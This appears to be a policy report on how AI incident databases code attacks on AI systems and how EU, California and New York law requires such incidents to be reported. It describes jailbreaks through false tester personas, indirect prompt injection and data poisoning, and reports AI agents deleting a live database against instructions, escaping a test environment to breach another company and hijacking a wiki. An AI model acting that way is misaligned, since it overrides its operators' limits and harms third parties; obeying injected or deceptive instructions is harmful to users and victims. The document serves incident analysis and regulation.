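- Subdomain 2.2, security vulnerabilities and attacks, covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to gain access, steal data or make a system behave unsafely.
- Domain 4, malicious actors and misuse, covers people who use AI for propaganda, cyberattacks, weapons or fraud.
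- Subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness, covers systems that do not perform reliably "under varying conditions".

A jailbreak that leads to a cyberattack fits all three categories, but the coder has to pick one. The model had a weakness, a person used it to attack someone, and the model's safety training failed on unusual input. The database has 283 incidents in domain 4, 261 in domain 7, and 76 in all of domain 2, which also includes privacy leaks. These totals do not show how many incidents in the two larger domains also involved an attack on the AI system.

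A language model assigned these codes. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that had Claude Sonnet read the reports on each incident, choose the codes and write a short justification for each. Mylius acknowledged that the tool still made mistakes, which the justifications help people find. Spot-checks suggested that its severity score differed from a human's by 1 or 2 points in about 20% of incidents. MIT, whose incident tracker also uses a language model, now says the tool agrees with a consensus of experts about as much as two individual experts agree with each other. But the definition does not make clear to human or machine coders whose intent to record.

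### Technical causes and confidence marks

The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme (GMF) classifies what went wrong inside the system. Pittaras and McGregor designed it for news reports that contain few technical details (*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*).

Pittaras and McGregor illustrate their coding method with a case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". The annotator first records the system's goal, which is translation, and looks up earlier incidents with the same goal. The annotator uses those incidents to identify the probable method, a neural network, and then the probable failures, biased data and too little data. The annotator links each label to a passage in the reports and marks the label "known" if it is almost certainly right or "potential" if it is probably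 right. When they had covered about 12% of the database, the two marks were about equally common.

These marks suit attacks, because outsiders can often see that a safeguard failed without knowing why. An incident can also have several causes. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists "generalization failure" and "unsafe exposure or access" as the most common known failures, with 68 and 47 incidents. Judging by their names, the first would fit a jailbreak where refusal training did not extend to a new kind of request, and the second would fit Meta's support assistant, though GMF has no field for an attacker.

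ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' methods, describes the same events from the attacker's side. Its entry on the 2025 espionage campaign, MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, identifies the group and describes how its operators "established personas to bypass AI guardrails". This can help a defender recognise the group's next attack, but a developer repairing the guardrails would need the kind of information that GMF collects.

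An older scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) lets a coder assign several types of failure to one incident. The AI Incident Database lists all three types for Tay: its behaviour did not match its designers' intentions, it became unsafe because of its inputs or surroundings, and nobody could adequately monitor or control it. This describes Microsoft's side of the incident much better than "toxic content" does, but it still leaves out the pranksters.

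### The OECD's broader definition

The definition of an AI incident from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) covers both misuse and failure. In the version that Sidhu and colleagues reproduce, an incident is an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health or rights, critical infrastructure, property, communities or the environment. An attack that combines misuse with a malfunction meets this definition in two ways, so the coder does not have to decide which mattered more. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard.

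The OECD's public monitor collects news stories and publishes an AI-generated explanation of why each event qualifies. These explanations tend to describe an attack as either misuse or malfunction. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) describes Claude as "being misused by hackers". OECD's *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) reports that the chatbot had a "malfunction in its security logic". Both events qualify under the definition, but a search of the explanations for malfunctions would find Meta's case and could miss Anthropic's.

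A third entry, the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), covers a demonstration by researchers at Mozilla's 0DIN that hidden instructions in a code repository could make Claude Code run malicious commands on a programmer's machine. It calls this "a malfunction or misuse". It also refers to "direct harm to developers" from access that it describes as only potential. This mistake is a good reason to heed the OECD's warning that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

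### Who drove the harm

In November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues published a codebook with explicit rules for attacks. They had combined records from the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and another curated collection, the AIAAIC Repository, into 9,001 separate incidents. To compare these with companies' risk disclosures, they used the MIT subdomains to give each incident one risk type. For close calls, they wrote rules that coders apply in a fixed order.

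The codebook first classifies incidents by who drove the harm. An incident belongs in domain 4 if a person deliberately used AI to cause the harm, and in domain 3 (misinformation) or 7 if the system failed or misbehaved on its own. A later rule puts an attack on the AI system itself under 2.2, even if personal data leaked as a result. The codebook's examples of 2.2 are jailbreaks, prompt injection, model theft and poisoning.

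The opening rule, read literally, would put the Instagram takeovers in domain 4, since hackers deliberately used Meta's assistant to harm people. Allmendinger and colleagues code the case as 2.2 instead. They seem to distinguish between AI as a weapon and AI as a target, which is sensible, but the rule does not state this distinction.

The espionage campaign is harder to classify, because the attackers targeted Claude and also used it to attack others. Under the codebook, coders choose the value that the material "centres on". The material on this campaign presumably centres on the break-ins, which belong under 4.2, cyberattacks.

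The choice affects the study's totals. Allmendinger and colleagues count 2.2, false information (3.1) and lack of robustness (7.3) as "system failures", but not domain 4. The Instagram takeovers therefore count as a system failure, while the espionage campaign probably would not, although a safeguard failed in both.

Another field records whether the harm came from the intended use of the system or from misuse, and whether the person misusing it was a deployer, a user or a third party, such as an attacker. An incident can therefore be coded as a system failure in one field and as misuse by a third party in another. Coders do not judge whether the provider could have foreseen the misuse, which the codebook treats as a legal question.

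### How reliable the codes are

Claude Opus 5.5 coded all 9,001 incidents and had to support each label with an exact quotation. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently coded 10% of them. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.92 between Opus and a human coder on 100 incidents. Between the two models, it was 0.88 to 0.90 for the risk type, depending on the run, and 0.66 to 0.84 for who had deployed the system.

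These scores are good, but two models from the same company may share a misreading. The human check may also have included few attacks on AI systems. All of domain 2 makes up about 8% of the coded incidents in the AI Incident Database, and if attacks were as rare in the human-checked sample, it would have included fewer than ten.

The deployer field caused more disagreement than the others, and it is also a problem in the databases. The AI Incident Database's entry *Meta AI Support Bot Reportedly Enabled Takeovers of High-Profile Instagram Accounts* lists "Meta, Instagram and hackers" as the deployers of Meta's assistant. Allmendinger and colleagues note that this is odd and list only Meta, because the hackers had no more authority over the assistant than any other member of the public.

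The label "deployer" makes more sense for the espionage campaign, because the operators did run Claude Code inside a framework of their own. The AI Incident Database's *GTG-1002* page lists the group as a deployer and Anthropic as the developer. The database has fields for developers, deployers, harmed parties and implicated systems but none for attackers, so an editor who wants to name an attacker has to use one of these. The record for Tay lists Microsoft and Tay itself as the developers and deployers, and does not include the pranksters in any field.

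### Failures without an adversary

The Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues released in September 2026, uses the class "safety failure" only for events without an adversary. One example is a coding agent at the software company Replit that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions not to make changes. The Instagram takeovers would not qualify, because hackers started them. An event can therefore be a "system failure" for Allmendinger and colleagues without being a "safety failure" in the registry.

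Kumar and colleagues use the narrow definition because they want to help people who design tests for agents, and many of those tests include only attacks. InjecAgent, which tests resistance to indirect prompt injection, has 1,054 cases, all triggered by an attacker's instruction. A developer who relied on it alone would be unprepared for the registry's 92 failures without an adversary, 87 of which did real harm. The definition was not meant to excuse developers whenever an attacker is present, but someone who treated the number of "safety failures" as the number of times companies were at fault would leave out every mixed case.

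One of the registry's other fields records whether the agent acted, was itself the target, produced output that a person then acted on, or only gave a response. Others record the route the attack took, the guardrails in place and whether anyone suffered real harm. The curators flagged 113 of the 487 records as debatable on who or what acted. A second person checked every record but could see the existing labels, so there is no independent measure of agreement. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

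### Four cases under five schemes

The table applies these schemes to four of the cases. (P) marks a published code, and (I) marks one inferred from the scheme's rules.

| Scheme | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Instagram takeovers, 2026 | EchoLeak, 2025 | Tay, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 4.2, cyberattacks; human, intentional, post-deployment (I) | 2.2, attack on an AI system; human, intentional, post-deployment (I) | 2.2; entity and intent unclear, post-deployment (I) | 1.2, toxic content; AI, unintentional, post-deployment (P) |
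| GMF | Refusal training did not generalise: potential (I) | Unsafe access: known (I) | Unsafe access: known (I) | Exposure to hostile users: known; learning from them: potential (I) |
| OECD monitor | Misuse (P); incident (I) | Malfunction; incident (P) | Malfunction; hazard (I) | Malfunction or misuse; incident (I) |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 4.2; misuse (I) | 2.2, a system failure (P); misuse by a third party (I) | Excluded, because no harm occurred (I) | 1.2 or 2.2; misuse by users (I) |
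| Agent Incident Registry | Attack in the wild; realised harm (I) | Attack in the wild; realised harm (I) | No realised harm (P); responsible disclosure (I) | Outside its period, 2022 to 2026 |

Some of the inferred codes are less certain than others. A coder might name AI as the main cause of the espionage campaign, since Claude did most of the tactical work. The OECD code for EchoLeak is inferred from the OECD's description of a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (OECD, 2025) describes that flaw as a malfunction that "could have directly led to harm".

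Whether a coding scheme counts EchoLeak depends on whether it requires actual harm. The AI Incident Database accepts near harm, and its source reports include BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The Agent Incident Registry lists the event and records that it harmed nobody. Allmendinger and colleagues count only harm that occurred, so EchoLeak would not add to their total of system failures.

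A coder who focuses on Tay's tweets will choose 1.2, as the AI Incident Database's software did, while one who focuses on the pranksters will choose 2.2. Only 2.2 would make Tay a system failure in the study by Allmendinger and colleagues.

### What a single label hides

When an incident involves both an attack and a system failure, giving it a single label can hide one of them from a search. Searching the MIT codes for attacks on AI systems would miss Tay, one of the best-known examples, and searching them for failed safeguards would probably miss the espionage campaign.

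The grouping of labels can also change a reader's impression. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* puts attacks on AI systems under intentional harm, next to misuse, and lists AI failures separately under unintentional harm. Allmendinger and colleagues put attacks on AI systems among the failures. An official who read the CSET report might conclude that such attacks call for better policing, while an official who read the other study might ask what the companies had done wrong.

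The number of failures coded as misuse is hard to estimate. MIT reports that domain 4 has more incidents than any other, but that the vast majority are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Many of these may involve tools that worked as their makers intended, such as a voice generator with no safeguards to break. Domain 4 could therefore contain fairly few jailbreaks.

Misuse records also often don't list anyone who could fix the system. Of the 3,828 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues placed in domain 4, 1,706 have neither a provider nor a deployer listed. The misuse label does not cause this gap. A victim of a deepfake scam, for example, may have no way of knowing which program made the video.

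Single labels are useful because each incident counts once, the totals add up, and researchers can compare one year with another. Without them, Allmendinger and colleagues could not easily have matched incidents to companies' disclosures. But a database can keep a main label for counting and record the rest of the case in other fields. *Whose Risks Count?* does this to some extent, and so does *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), which codes the type of failure, the harm and the harmed party separately for 499 incidents. It found that most incidents arose from how people used a system but harmed someone other than the user, which a single label per incident could not have shown.

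### Separate fields for the attacker, the weakness and the safeguard

The most useful fields for an attack would be the attacker, the weakness exploited and the safeguard that failed. In the espionage campaign, the attacker was GTG-1002, the weakness was that Claude could not verify a cover story, and the failed safeguard was its refusal training. EchoLeak had no malicious attacker, so the attacker field would be empty, but the record could still list the safeguards that the researchers' email got past. Investigators could search by attacker and developers by weakness, and neither would have to accept the other's description of the event.

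Separate fields also let coders record a disagreement that a single label would force them to settle too early. Allmendinger and colleagues count the Instagram takeovers as a system failure, but in another field they code the harm as arising in "human interaction", which their codebook uses for "a working system turned against someone through its use". Meta and its critics disagreed about whether the system was working.

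The main difficulty is finding evidence of whether safeguards held. The Agent Incident Registry has a field for this, but the sources lacked this information for 390 of its 487 records. The curators enter "unknown" in these cases rather than assume there was no safeguard. They also note that people seldom report controls that worked, so even complete records would make safeguards look worse than they are.

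Bieringer and colleagues argue for recording the exact exploit, because many weaknesses in AI models are well known but it is often unclear whether anyone has exploited them in practice. Recording it would make the weakness field more informative, but attackers could also use a public database to learn what to try. The registry therefore publishes short excerpts and no new attack code.

Much of the evidence also comes from companies with an interest in how others see the event. GMF's confidence marks would help coders account for this. For the espionage campaign, a coder could mark the false cover story as known and the group's link to the Chinese state as potential, since outsiders have mostly had to rely on Anthropic for evidence of that link.

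Adding fields creates more work and more disagreement between coders. In the study by Allmendinger and colleagues, the two models agreed less often about who had suffered the harm and where it arose than about the risk type, with kappas between 0.73 and 0.83. That is still substantial agreement, and language models have made coding much cheaper. Some loss of reliability seems acceptable if the records include both the attacker and the failure.

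### Records without obligations

None of these databases requires companies to report incidents or repair systems. The AI Incident Database depends on voluntary submissions, which MIT warns will bias the sample, and the OECD monitor depends on the press. Attacks therefore tend to be recorded only after someone has made them public. The AI Incident Database gives 31 May 2026 as the approximate date of the Instagram takeovers. Allmendinger and colleagues use 17 April, when the breach began.

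Companies rarely volunteer this information to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at 1,901 incidents with securities filings from before and after the event, and found that companies had themselves reported only 33. Some companies did change their products after an incident. Cruise, for example, recalled the software in all 950 of its self-driving cars after an accident in October 2023. The researchers attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

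Officials may use a database's totals to decide which problems deserve attention, so the way an incident is coded can affect the pressure to act, but it does not require anyone to do so. In 2023, Pittaras and McGregor observed that AI had no mandatory incident reporting, which aviation has long had. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws that require some AI companies to report certain incidents, and those laws use their own definitions.

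## Reporting duties in European Union law

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Two of its articles require companies to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit, and Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models. An attack on the system does not by itself exempt a company from either duty. But the definition of a serious incident depends partly on how the system performed, so whether an event is classed as misuse or failure can still determine whether anyone has to report it.

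### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, an event is a serious incident if an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system leads, "directly or indirectly", to at least one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
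- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act does not define "incident" on its own. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted broad industry criticism of the vague terms in this list. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, released for consultation in September 2025, describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance and plays down the difference between an incident and a malfunction. Its examples include misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour, all of which an attacker can cause.

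The OECD's definition also covers harm from the "use" of an AI system, a word that the EU's definition lacks. If a criminal uses a system that works as its maker intended, the event fits the OECD's definition more easily than the EU's.

The words "directly or indirectly" make causation easier to establish. In the Commission's reading, an incident causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would probably not have occurred without it. For example, if a system misreads a scan and a patient suffers because a doctor relied on the result, the misreading still counts as a cause, even though the doctor made the decision. The people in the Commission's examples act in good faith, unlike an attacker, but the test has no exception for someone who wants the harm to happen.

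The list of harms excludes far more attacks than the causation test does. Under the Commission's draft, damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose. Copying a company's files does not stop the company from using them. A disruption of infrastructure has to be irreversible, which could mean that engineers must rebuild a plant or that nobody can restore lost patient records. An attack that cut off a city's water for a day might not qualify.

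The remaining category is fundamental rights, which include privacy and data protection. The Commission wants companies to report only breaches that significantly interfere with these rights on a large scale. Its examples are recruitment and credit systems that discriminate and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of some ethnic backgrounds. None of these examples involves stolen data, so it is unclear how large a data theft would have to be to be reportable.

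### Whether a jailbreak is a malfunction

Under the Commission's draft, a system malfunctions if one of its functions does not perform as intended or if it does not deliver the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. The provider must meet that stated performance both for the system's intended purpose and for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", the Act's term for use outside the intended purpose that may result from human behaviour the provider could foresee.

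Every large provider foresees jailbreaks, since it trains its models to refuse harmful requests and pays testers to get around that training. Suppose a provider's documentation states that its model will not help with cyberattacks, and a user gets such help with a familiar kind of jailbreak. The user has misused the model, but the model has also malfunctioned, because it failed under conditions in which the provider said it would work, and on this reading the provider cannot use the misuse as a defence.

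A provider could try to avoid this result by promising less in its documentation. That would not help much with the other kind of malfunction, because a safeguard that lets a forbidden request through has not performed as intended, regardless of what the provider promised.

However, one sentence in the draft would exclude incidents that result from "wrong, unexpected use" or unexpected errors by the system's users. A provider could argue that a hacker who lies to a model is using it wrongly and unexpectedly. But the same sentence includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, which can hardly be unexpected. The most natural way to reconcile the two is to make reporting depend on how new the trick was, so that a provider would have to report harm from a well-known type of jailbreak but perhaps not from one that nobody had imagined.

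This result would be odd, because the Commission's first stated aim for Article 73 is to give authorities early warning of dangerous patterns, and they need warning of new attacks more than of old ones. The final wording should settle the point.

The exclusion refers only to a system's users, so a provider would find it much harder to keep indirect prompt injection and data poisoning out of the definition than a jailbreak by a customer. When a job applicant hides instructions in a CV, the user is the recruiter, who has done nothing wrong or unexpected. The same is true of a company whose model learned from documents that a stranger planted.

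Legislators have since accepted, for one kind of harm, that providers should expect people to circumvent safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. Since 2 December, the amended Act has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can apply to a system made for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. According to the regulation's preamble, providers must take account of "reasonably foreseeable circumvention" that needs no significant technical modification, and must correct circumvention that people observe or report.

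A business that gets around the safeguards to make such images also breaks the ban. One jailbreak can therefore put both the person who performed it and the provider in breach of the same article, although a provider with reasonable safeguards would not be at fault merely because someone got around them. The rule covers only this material, but if a jailbreak that produces an image is foreseeable, it would be strange to call one that produces code for a cyberattack unforeseeable.

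### Who reports under Article 73

The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator of products, in the country where the incident occurred. According to *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it must do so immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. It falls to 10 days if someone has died, and to 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly unlawful conduct that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A provider that does not yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report first.

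The deployer often learns of a problem before the provider does. Article 26 requires the deployer to tell the provider immediately, which the Commission interprets as within 24 hours, and then to tell the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the provider does not reply within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. An employer therefore could not wait for the software company to act if the employer's recruitment tool began rejecting every applicant from one ethnic group after an attack.

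Under the Omnibus, the AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as those built into very large online platforms. These include many of the best-known products. Their providers report to the AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority.

Other EU laws can narrow the duty. For AI that helps run water, gas or electricity supplies, the Commission's draft limits Article 73 reporting to breaches of fundamental rights, because operators already report disruptions under other rules. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice. But another passage in the draft says that providers should treat some disruptions reported under NIS2 as serious incidents under the AI Act as well.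 The draft does not explain how to reconcile the two passages.

The company that has to report may not be the one that built the system. If a bank uses a general chatbot to decide who gets a loan, the bank has given it a high-risk purpose and becomes its provider under Article 25. The bank then has to report incidents and correct the system, although it probably cannot retrain the model. The Omnibus requires the original provider to help, for example by sharing known failure modes and giving technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

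After reporting, the provider has to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must first tell the authorities if an investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The Commission's draft lists software updates, changes to log files and the overwriting of training data as possible alterations. A provider can still fix a vulnerability quickly after an attack, but it has to give notice first. If a model was poisoned, the training data may be the only evidence of who planted the documents, so a provider that cleaned the data and discarded the original could destroy the case against the attacker.

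### When the high-risk duties begin

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that date, published a draft in September and invited comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission appeared not to have issued one by early December 2026, so the interpretations above are provisional.

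The Omnibus has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Its stated reasons are late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as lifts and toys.

Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus did not postpone it, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the Omnibus did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, as well as the deployer's duty to inform the provider. It is hard to see how a provider could already have to report on a high-risk system when the classification rules do not yet apply, but the text does not state that the reporting duty is suspended until they do.

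Many systems could also remain exempt after those dates. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment tool released in November 2027 could stay outside Article 73 as long as its design stayed much the same. This rule might discourage repairs if regulators decided that retraining a model to resist attacks was a significant change.

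The postponed rules include Article 15, which deals most directly with robustness. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to inputs designed to make a model make mistakes. The Omnibus lists "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the risks inherent to AI systems, next to bias and poor accuracy. EU law thus treats weakness under attack as a property of the system and makes the provider responsible for it.

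Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity, which is less than perfect resistance. Standards should eventually give providers and regulators a way to measure it. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards they were preparing for high-risk systems, on quality management. Alternatively, a system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

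It is also uncertain whether a paying customer who jailbreaks a model is an "unauthorised third party". The customer is allowed to use the system, but not in that way. The phrase is a much better fit for someone who sends a hostile email or poisons a public website.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Claude and GPT models are general-purpose AI models. The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Article 55 requires these providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, conduct adversarial testing and protect the models from cyberattacks. They must also record serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

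These duties began to apply in August 2025, but Article 55 sets no deadline in days for reporting, and the Act's definition of a serious incident refers only to AI systems, not to models. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills both gaps for companies that sign it. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that serious incidents under the Code include major cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks or the theft of a model's weights. The table compares the Code's deadlines for a first report with those in Article 73.

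| Type of incident | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other listed harm | 15 days | 15 days |

The cybersecurity category is the most important difference for attacks, because under the Code a provider may have to report a break-in within five days even if it harms nobody's health and destroys no property. Signatories must also update their reports and keep them for at least five years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

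The rules are less clear about whose security has to be breached. Someone who steals a model's weights has breached the provider's security, but a customer who uses a jailbroken model to carry out a cyberattack may leave the provider's own computers untouched. Tech Policy Press has pointed out that the criteria for incidents with general-purpose models remain partly unspecified.

In an accident in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) concluded that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones might not be. Their conclusion supports the broader reading because the damaged systems belonged to another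 company.

The reporting rules are harder to apply when no harm has been demonstrated. OpenAI also filed an EU report after its agents took over a German wiki, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* found that nobody had explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. Nothing had been stolen, so neither the 5-day nor the 15-day limit clearly applied. The Fable 5 jailbreak, which had no known victim, would raise the same problem. A provider could probably leave such a jailbreak unreported without breaking the Code's deadlines.

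The Next Web identified another gap: Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one it had never released. A company could make the same argument if an attacker poisoned a model it used only internally.

Signing the Code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act, and a company that refuses to sign must still obey Article 55. The Commission has published a template for serious incident reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has also made clear that a provider does not admit wrongdoing by filing one. A company can therefore report an attack and still maintain that the attacker was to blame.

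The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It sent its first requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the recent accidents the first test of the rules. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards. Such requests let regulators learn about some events that no deadline clearly covers, but only if they already know enough to ask.

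### Exploited vulnerabilities and leaked data

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning most hardware and software sold in the EU, whether or not it contains AI. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents, since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

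A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The manufacturer does not have to show that anyone suffered one of the AI Act's listed harms. The reporting duty is unusual because it requires both a weakness in the product and misuse by an attacker.

The law may not cover an AI service that runs entirely on the provider's servers, because it covers remote processing only when a product needs that processing to perform one of its functions. It is also uncertain whether regulators will treat a model's susceptibility to jailbreaks as a vulnerability. The definition is broad enough to include any exploitable weakness, but its drafters had ordinary software flaws in mind.

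The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds a duty when an attack exposes personal data. The organisation that decides how and why to use the data, called the controller, normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. A company that only handles data on the controller's behalf, such as a cloud provider, must alert the controller. These duties apply whether a hacker, a faulty program or a careless employee caused the breach.

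### The espionage campaign, the Instagram takeovers and EchoLeak

The table applies these rules to three cases as if all the rules had been in force, each case had affected people in the EU and, for Article 73, the systems had been high-risk. The systems probably were not high-risk, because Annex III does not list programming agents, customer-service chatbots or office assistants. That alone would mean that Article 73 required no report in any of the three cases.

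| Rule | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Instagram takeovers, 2026 | EchoLeak, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Doubtful | Possibly; Meta to the AI Office within 15 days, or 2 if the infringement was widespread | No report |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the Code | Probably; Anthropic to the AI Office within 5 days | Doubtful | No report |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Doubtful | Probably; Meta within 24 hours | No report |
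| GDPR | The hacked organisations within 72 hours, if the thieves took personal data | Meta within 72 hours | No report |
| Who must correct the AI system | Anthropic | Meta | Microsoft |

In the espionage campaign, the harm required by Article 73 is harder to establish than the malfunction. The operators claimed to be security testers, which a provider could foresee, and Claude did what its training should have prevented. But they stole information, which counts as a listed harm only if the theft seriously interfered with many people's rights. Anthropic did not publish enough about the stolen data to determine whether it did.

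The Code gives a clearer answer if "cyberattacks" includes attacks that customers carry out with a model. Anthropic has signed the Code, and its investigation lasted ten days, so it would probably have had to send its first report halfway through the investigation. The causation test should not be an obstacle, even if the group could have broken into some of the same organisations without Claude, because the test concerns the harm as it actually occurred.

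The deployer's duty to report would have been useless here because it seems to fall on the hackers. The AI Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses a system under their own authority for more than personal purposes, and Article 26 would have required such a deployer to tell Anthropic about the incident within 24 hours. The victims did have an interest in warning the authorities, and they could report under NIS2 and the GDPR, but they might not have known that the hackers had used an AI model.

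It is uncertain whether the campaign involved an actively exploited vulnerability. Claude Code is probably a product with digital elements, because users install it as software. However, the operators ran it from their own accounts, so a regulator would have to decide that lying to Anthropic's system counted as exploiting it without permission. Either way, Article 55 would require Anthropic to reduce the risk of a repetition, and only Anthropic could change Claude's training or classifiers.

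The Instagram takeovers fit the GDPR best. The hackers could see users' personal details, so Meta would have had to notify the data protection authority by about 3 June, three days after it discovered the breach. It would probably have had to report the faulty recovery system sooner, under the Cyber Resilience Act. It is uncertain whether code on Meta's servers counts as part of the Instagram app under that Act, but the app needs the code to let people recover their accounts.

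Under Article 73, Meta could repeat its argument that the AI agent worked and only a separate check failed. This argument would be weak, because the test in the Commission's draft is whether the AI system as a whole performed as intended, and a support assistant that gave strangers access to other people's accounts did not. It is less certain that the incident caused one of the listed harms. About 20,000 accounts may be a large enough scale, but the third harm on the list is a breach of legal obligations, and hackers can read someone's data without there being such a breach. An authority would have to find that someone had broken a duty, most likely that Meta had failed to secure the data. Meta would therefore have to decide whether it might have broken the law before it knew whether to report.

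Meta's argument would be stronger under Article 55, which concerns models. If the fault was in the code that checked addresses, the incident may be only weak evidence about the model, and it is not publicly known whether that model was powerful enough to carry systemic risk. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so the five-day limit would not bind it directly. It would still be the only company able to correct the assistant. The EU's Product Liability Directive and national law would determine whether it also owed its users compensation.

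None of these rules would have required anyone to report EchoLeak, even though the flaw was critical. The AI Act has no duty to report near misses, and the other duties would apply only if there had been an attack or a data leak. There was no evidence of either. Microsoft could have told the authorities about the flaw voluntarily.

Microsoft would still have had to repair Copilot. Article 15 would require this if the system were high-risk, and from December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will oblige manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities "without delay". A regulator might ask whether the four months Microsoft took were too long, but might not have known about the flaw until Microsoft had fixed it.

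If a criminal had used the same email, the reporting duties would have been different, even though the flaw and the repair would have been the same. Microsoft would have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack. It would also have had to alert the customers whose data had leaked, and each of them might have had to notify a data protection authority.

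## Reporting duties in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose a similar duty from 1 January 2027. Under both laws, a developer must report a serious enough incident whether an attacker misused the model or the model malfunctioned. But the threshold is so high that probably none of the attacks described so far would have required a report.

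### Four kinds of critical safety incident

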